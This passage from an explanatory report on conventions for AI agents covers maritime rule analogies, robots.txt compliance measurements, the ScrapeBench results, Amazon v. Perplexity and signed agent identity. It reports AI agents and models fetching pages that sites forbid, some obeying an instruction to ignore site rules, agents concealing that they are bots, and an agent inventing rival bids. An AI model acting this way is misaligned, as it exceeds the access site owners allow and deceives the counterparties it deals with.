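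The master also needs time to understand what is happening. The crossing example allowed 15 minutes, although a remote centre may be running several ships at once. Two trading agents can exchange offers and close a deal in seconds, so a human with the power to override them may step in too late. Requiring human approval before certain deals would be safer than relying on an override.

Two other parts of the MASS Code would suit agents better. Under the first, ships should keep records detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, store them for at least 30 days and give them to accident investigators on request. Under the second, inspectors should survey a ship again after a major change to the software that runs its autonomous functions. But AI developers can change how millions of agents bargain without anyone outside the company checking first.

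### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

People who wanted voluntary rules and people who wanted laws were both partly right. Owners adopted Trinity House's rules before any law required it, and dozens of countries copied the rules of 1863 without a treaty, mainly because almost nobody gains from a collision. A captain who ignores Rule 15 risks the ship and perhaps the crew's lives. A firm that uses an AI agent, however, may gain when the agent breaks a convention, as when a retailer's agent invents a rival bid and gets a cheaper tent.

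B's officer can also see whether A has turned, whereas an invented bid looks just like a real one. Even at sea, electronic signals are easier to fake than a ship itself. The tracking signals ships now use can be forged, which is partly why the IMO has approved a new system for exchanging data between ships. It is due in 2028 and can authenticate signals.

Finally, ships change more slowly than AI models. A merchant ship may sail for 25 years, and the rule for crossing ships has outlasted the change from sail to diesel. AI developers replace their models within months, so a treaty that took five years to come into force could be out of date by then, unless it covered only conduct, such as which agent yields.

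The comparison therefore works for some agent conventions and not for others:

| Convention for agents | Closest rule at sea | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Which agent yields when two want to edit the same file** | Rule 15 on crossing ships | Well, if both lose from a clash |
| **Saying that it is an AI and whom it acts for** | Lights at night | Well for honest agents, but dishonest ones gain by hiding |
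| **When an offer binds** | The passing side | Partly, since any clear rule prevents mistakes but each rule favours one side |
| **When a human must approve** | The master's power to intervene | Partly, since a deal may close before anyone can step in |
| **Not inventing rival bids** | None | Poorly, since breaking the rule pays and is hard to detect |
| **Matching competitors' prices** | None | Not at all, since customers lose when sellers coordinate |

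The conventions that fit well could probably follow shipping's path, but faster, because developers can update software more quickly than owners can replace ships. Somebody would publish a rule based on existing practice, most developers would adopt it, and a law would later bind the rest. The larboard helm rule is a reason to test such a rule before making it binding, since a rule can cause accidents even when almost everyone follows it.

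A rule against inventing bids would need records and penalties from the start, because dividing losses by fault would help only after someone had discovered the false bid.

The most useful precedent for identifying agents may come from American courts before 1838, when Congress first required ships to carry lights. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, if two ships collided at night and only one had shown a light, courts generally blamed the dark one. Courts could likewise presume that the owner of an agent that hides its identity is at fault when a deal goes wrong. Owners would then have a reason to identify their agents even if no law required it, as long as the victim could still find out who the owner was.

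## Whether agents obey a voluntary rule: robots.txt and agent identification

Since 1994, website owners have used a text file, robots.txt, to list which pages automated visitors may fetch. Compliance is voluntary. Search engines adopted the rule, but AI companies disagree about whether it applies to their agents.

### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster proposed the file after crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page, overwhelmed Koster's own website. It was a de facto standard for more than 20 years, according to Illyes, in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, before the IETF published it as a formal one, RFC 9309, in 2022. A shop's file might contain three lines:

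```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /baskets/
Allow: /baskets/help
```

The first line applies to every crawler, though a shop can name a particular one instead. The second is a request to stay out of all addresses that begin with /baskets/, and the third makes an exception for the help page. Both of these lines match that page, but a crawler should follow the longer match, so it may fetch the page. It may also fetch anything the file doesn't mention, such as the page for a tent.

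*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), the IETF standard, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules in a site's robots.txt file, which are "not a form of access authorization". A shop that wants to keep a page private needs a password, because robots.txt is public and listing the page there would show anyone where to find it.

### Why the bargain weakened

Search engines had good reason to obey robots.txt, because site owners let them copy pages in return for visitors and could block a crawler that caused trouble. Suppose each fetch costs a shop a tenth of a cent and each visitor is worth five cents. A search engine that fetches ten pages for every visitor it sends leaves the shop four cents better off per visitor, while an AI service that fetches 200 leaves it 15 cents worse off.

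The real figures vary, but they have moved in that direction. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries only about 1% of the time. It also reports that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Many site owners have responded with bans. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of top sites ban AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% ban all bots.

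An AI company also has more to lose by obeying robots.txt than a search engine did. A search engine that skips one shop can still show plenty of other results, but an assistant that skips the shop its user asked about has failed at the task, and the user may switch to a competitor whose agent fetched the page.

### What the measurements found

In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, put increasingly strict rules on a busy university website, each for two weeks, and compared how bots behaved. The table gives the share of their behaviour that complied:

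| | Wait 30 seconds between pages | Fetch only one section | Fetch nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All bots** | 62% | 31% | 26% |
| **AI assistants** | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| **AI search crawlers** | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| **Crawlers collecting AI training data** | 56% | 35% | 77% |

Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. The first column overstates how many bots responded to the rule, because many already waited 30 seconds between pages before it was introduced. Companies' promises did not always predict how their crawlers behaved. BrightEdge, a marketing company, promised that its crawler would respect robots.txt, but the crawler completely ignored the total ban. Some visitors use another bot's name, so impostors may account for a few of the failures.

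The figures for AI assistants match those of a single bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Under the total ban, it requested only robots.txt. Kim and colleagues listed it among the bots whose makers had promised to comply.

By late 2026 that had apparently changed. Chen and colleagues set up two websites, asked AI models from several companies about pages on them, and gave each question its own web address so they could trace every request. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User, and none that they could attribute to xAI. OpenAI's documentation now states that because a human starts these fetches, "robots.txt rules may not apply". The test file allowed everyone in, so the experiment didn't test whether agents that read the file would obey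 a ban, though an agent that never reads it could obey one only by accident.

Other voluntary signals were no more effective. An overloaded server can signal that visitors should wait before trying again, but none of the services waited. When the researchers' server specified a ten-second wait, Anthropic's fetcher gave up after one request, OpenAI's made three or four, and xAI's made five to seven. One behaviour improved in mid-October 2026, when Anthropic's fetcher began to get a fresh copy of the researchers' pages if they were marked as not to be stored. Developers can evidently start or stop following an existing rule without a new protocol.

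Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, tested the models rather than the companies' fetchers. They gave six models a tool for fetching pages and told each to scrape, or automatically copy, the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid this. These are the shares of sites that each model left alone:

| | Plain request | Site's rules pasted in, with a strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
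|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Near 0% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Near 0% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | Near 0% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| **GPT-5.2** | Near 0% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 11% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| **Qwen3 Max** | Near 0% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Claude's 99.7% is weak evidence that it follows sites' rules, because given the same instruction it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that didn't forbid it. It was probably reacting to the word "ignore" in the instruction. The middle column is more encouraging, since it suggests that most of these models can follow a site's rules when given the text. Few users will provide that text, but a developer could build the agent to do so.

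The benchmark is a harsh test of compliance with robots.txt in particular. Only 602 of the sites banned scraping there, and the rest did so in their terms of service, which people rarely read either. The 180 people who took a version of the test complied about as often as the agents. Imperial and colleagues also count a single page fetched at a user's request as a violation, though it is disputed whether such a fetch is scraping.

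Counts from live websites suggest that violations are common but not universal. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit found that about 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified in Europe reached forbidden pages in the first half of 2026. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend. TollBit also sells tools for monitoring and charging bots, so it has an interest in high numbers.

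### Whether an agent counts as a robot or as its user

OpenAI's position has some merit. Someone who asks an agent for the price of a tent could have opened the page in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt first. Koster's standard defines crawlers as "automated clients" and gives search engines as the example. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't address fetches that a user triggers.

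But an agent differs from a browser because it hands the page to software, so the person may never see the shop's advertisements or its other products. One question can trigger 10 to 40 fetches, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answer one user's question from a copy of a page they fetched for another, which goes beyond acting for a single user.

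Anthropic applies robots.txt even when a user asks for the page. A shop that bans all agents may therefore lose the customers who use Claude, while ChatGPT continues to serve the rest. This puts the company that follows the rule at a disadvantage.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its browser, Comet, was shopping on someone's behalf. Comet's optional agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that such agents could not use its store. Amazon could have blocked the agent if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

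Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Both laws cover people who access a computer without permission, so the case depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that the customer was, and that its agent, like Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, had no intentions beyond the customer's instructions. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate a shop by itself, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the agent. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung said much of the case depended on the proper analogy.

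The courts went back and forth:

- **9 March 2026:** A district judge, who had indicated that it was a close call, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's agent from Amazon's store.
- **17 March:** The order was due to take effect, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).
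- **4 August:** The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order.
- **10 September:** It turned down Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. Smith treated the agent as a tool that the customer uses to access Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

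The decision narrowly supports the view that an agent stands in for its user. Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before the court, and left open what would happen if Perplexity had more control over the agent. The court didn't decide whether an agent should identify itself, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

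Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has since turned to those terms, filing a new version of its complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. But it was the shoppers who agreed to the terms, and few retailers want to sue their customers. A lot may therefore depend on whether a court will apply the terms to the company that made the agent.

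The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, which it said also failed to identify itself. Amazon's spokesperson said that such services should "operate openly" and respect a seller's decision not to take part. Amazon needs agents to identify themselves before it can enforce such a decision, but developers have little reason to identify their agents if doing so leads straight to a ban. Perplexity claims that Amazon mainly wants to promote its own AI tools and show people advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

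### More precise requests

One proposed fix is to let site owners make more specific requests. Robots.txt only lets them allow or forbid a fetch, whereas the IETF's AIPREF group is working on a way to state what AI companies may do with the content. Cloudflare already has something similar. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes its Content-Signal line, which owners add to robots.txt to state separate preferences about search, AI input and AI training. A tent shop could allow search engines and shopping agents but ask that nobody train a model on its customers' reviews.

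This would help developers who want to comply but can't tell what a general ban is meant to cover, though it would give others no new reason to comply. Chen and colleagues add that existing rules apply to the page as the site served it, and that no current signal limits how many answers a company may produce from one stored copy.

### Proving which agent is calling

The other repair deals with identity. At present a visitor states its own name, and anybody can state the same one. Chen and colleagues describe proposals at the IETF to tie an agent's identity to a cryptographic signature, and Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth uses signatures too. In outline, a signed request from the retailer's buying agent to Cascade, the tent supplier, would work like this:

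1. The agent's developer creates two matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other under its own name.
2. The agent asks for Cascade's price list. It attaches the developer's name, Cascade's address, the time, and a signature that it computes from all of these with the secret key.
3. Cascade's server looks up the published key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone without the secret key made the signature, or if anyone has altered the details.
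4. The server also checks the address and the time, so that nobody can reuse an old request or send one meant for another shop.
5. Cascade then applies whatever rule it has for this developer's agents, such as letting them in, limiting how many pages they fetch, or turning them away.

The signature proves who sent the request, but not that the sender will behave well. It also doesn't show what the retailer has authorised the agent to spend, which a payment mandate does. Its main benefit is that Cascade can hold a developer responsible for what its agents did before.

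Whether developers sign their agents' requests will depend on how sites treat signed agents. Suppose an agent with a clean record visits 100 shops. If 50 refuse all signed agents, and only 20 detect and refuse an unsigned one, the agent can use 30 fewer shops if it signs. If all but five shops instead admit signed agents with clean records, it can use 15 more if it signs. Shops that use identification mainly to keep agents out will therefore find that few agents identify themselves.

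### Who keeps the list of approved agents

Most small shops won't judge hundreds of developers themselves. They will probably accept a list from the company that carries their traffic, which gives that company a lot of power over who can do business online. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that, for new sites, one large network already blocks the bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements by default. A new developer's agent could have a valid signature and still be blocked from much of the web. If the company that keeps the list also sells an agent, it has a reason to delay approving rivals, though shutting them out can break competition law.

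Defenders of signatures can answer that proving an agent's identity is a separate step from approving the agent. If developers publish their own keys, any shop can check a signature without asking a central authority, and can choose between several lists of approved agents or write its own. This is a good answer for a large retailer with engineers, but a weaker one for a small shop that never changes the default setting. Whoever keeps a widely used list should therefore at least have to publish its criteria and hear appeals.

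### When a voluntary rule lasts

Robots.txt lasted for decades among search engines because both they and the sites benefited, and either could end the arrangement. Neither condition holds as firmly for AI agents. A site may get little in return for being read, and it can't refuse a visitor it can't recognise. Compliance therefore depends on each company's own sense of what it owes sites. That sense of obligation still has some effect, as Anthropic's fetcher shows, but OpenAI seems to have dropped its commitment within two years, and site owners could do little about it.

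Without enforcement, a shared field for stating how long a price is valid should work better than robots.txt, because it helps both sides. A rule that agents identify themselves could also last if sites reward the agents that follow it. A promise not to invent rival bids looks more like robots.txt today.
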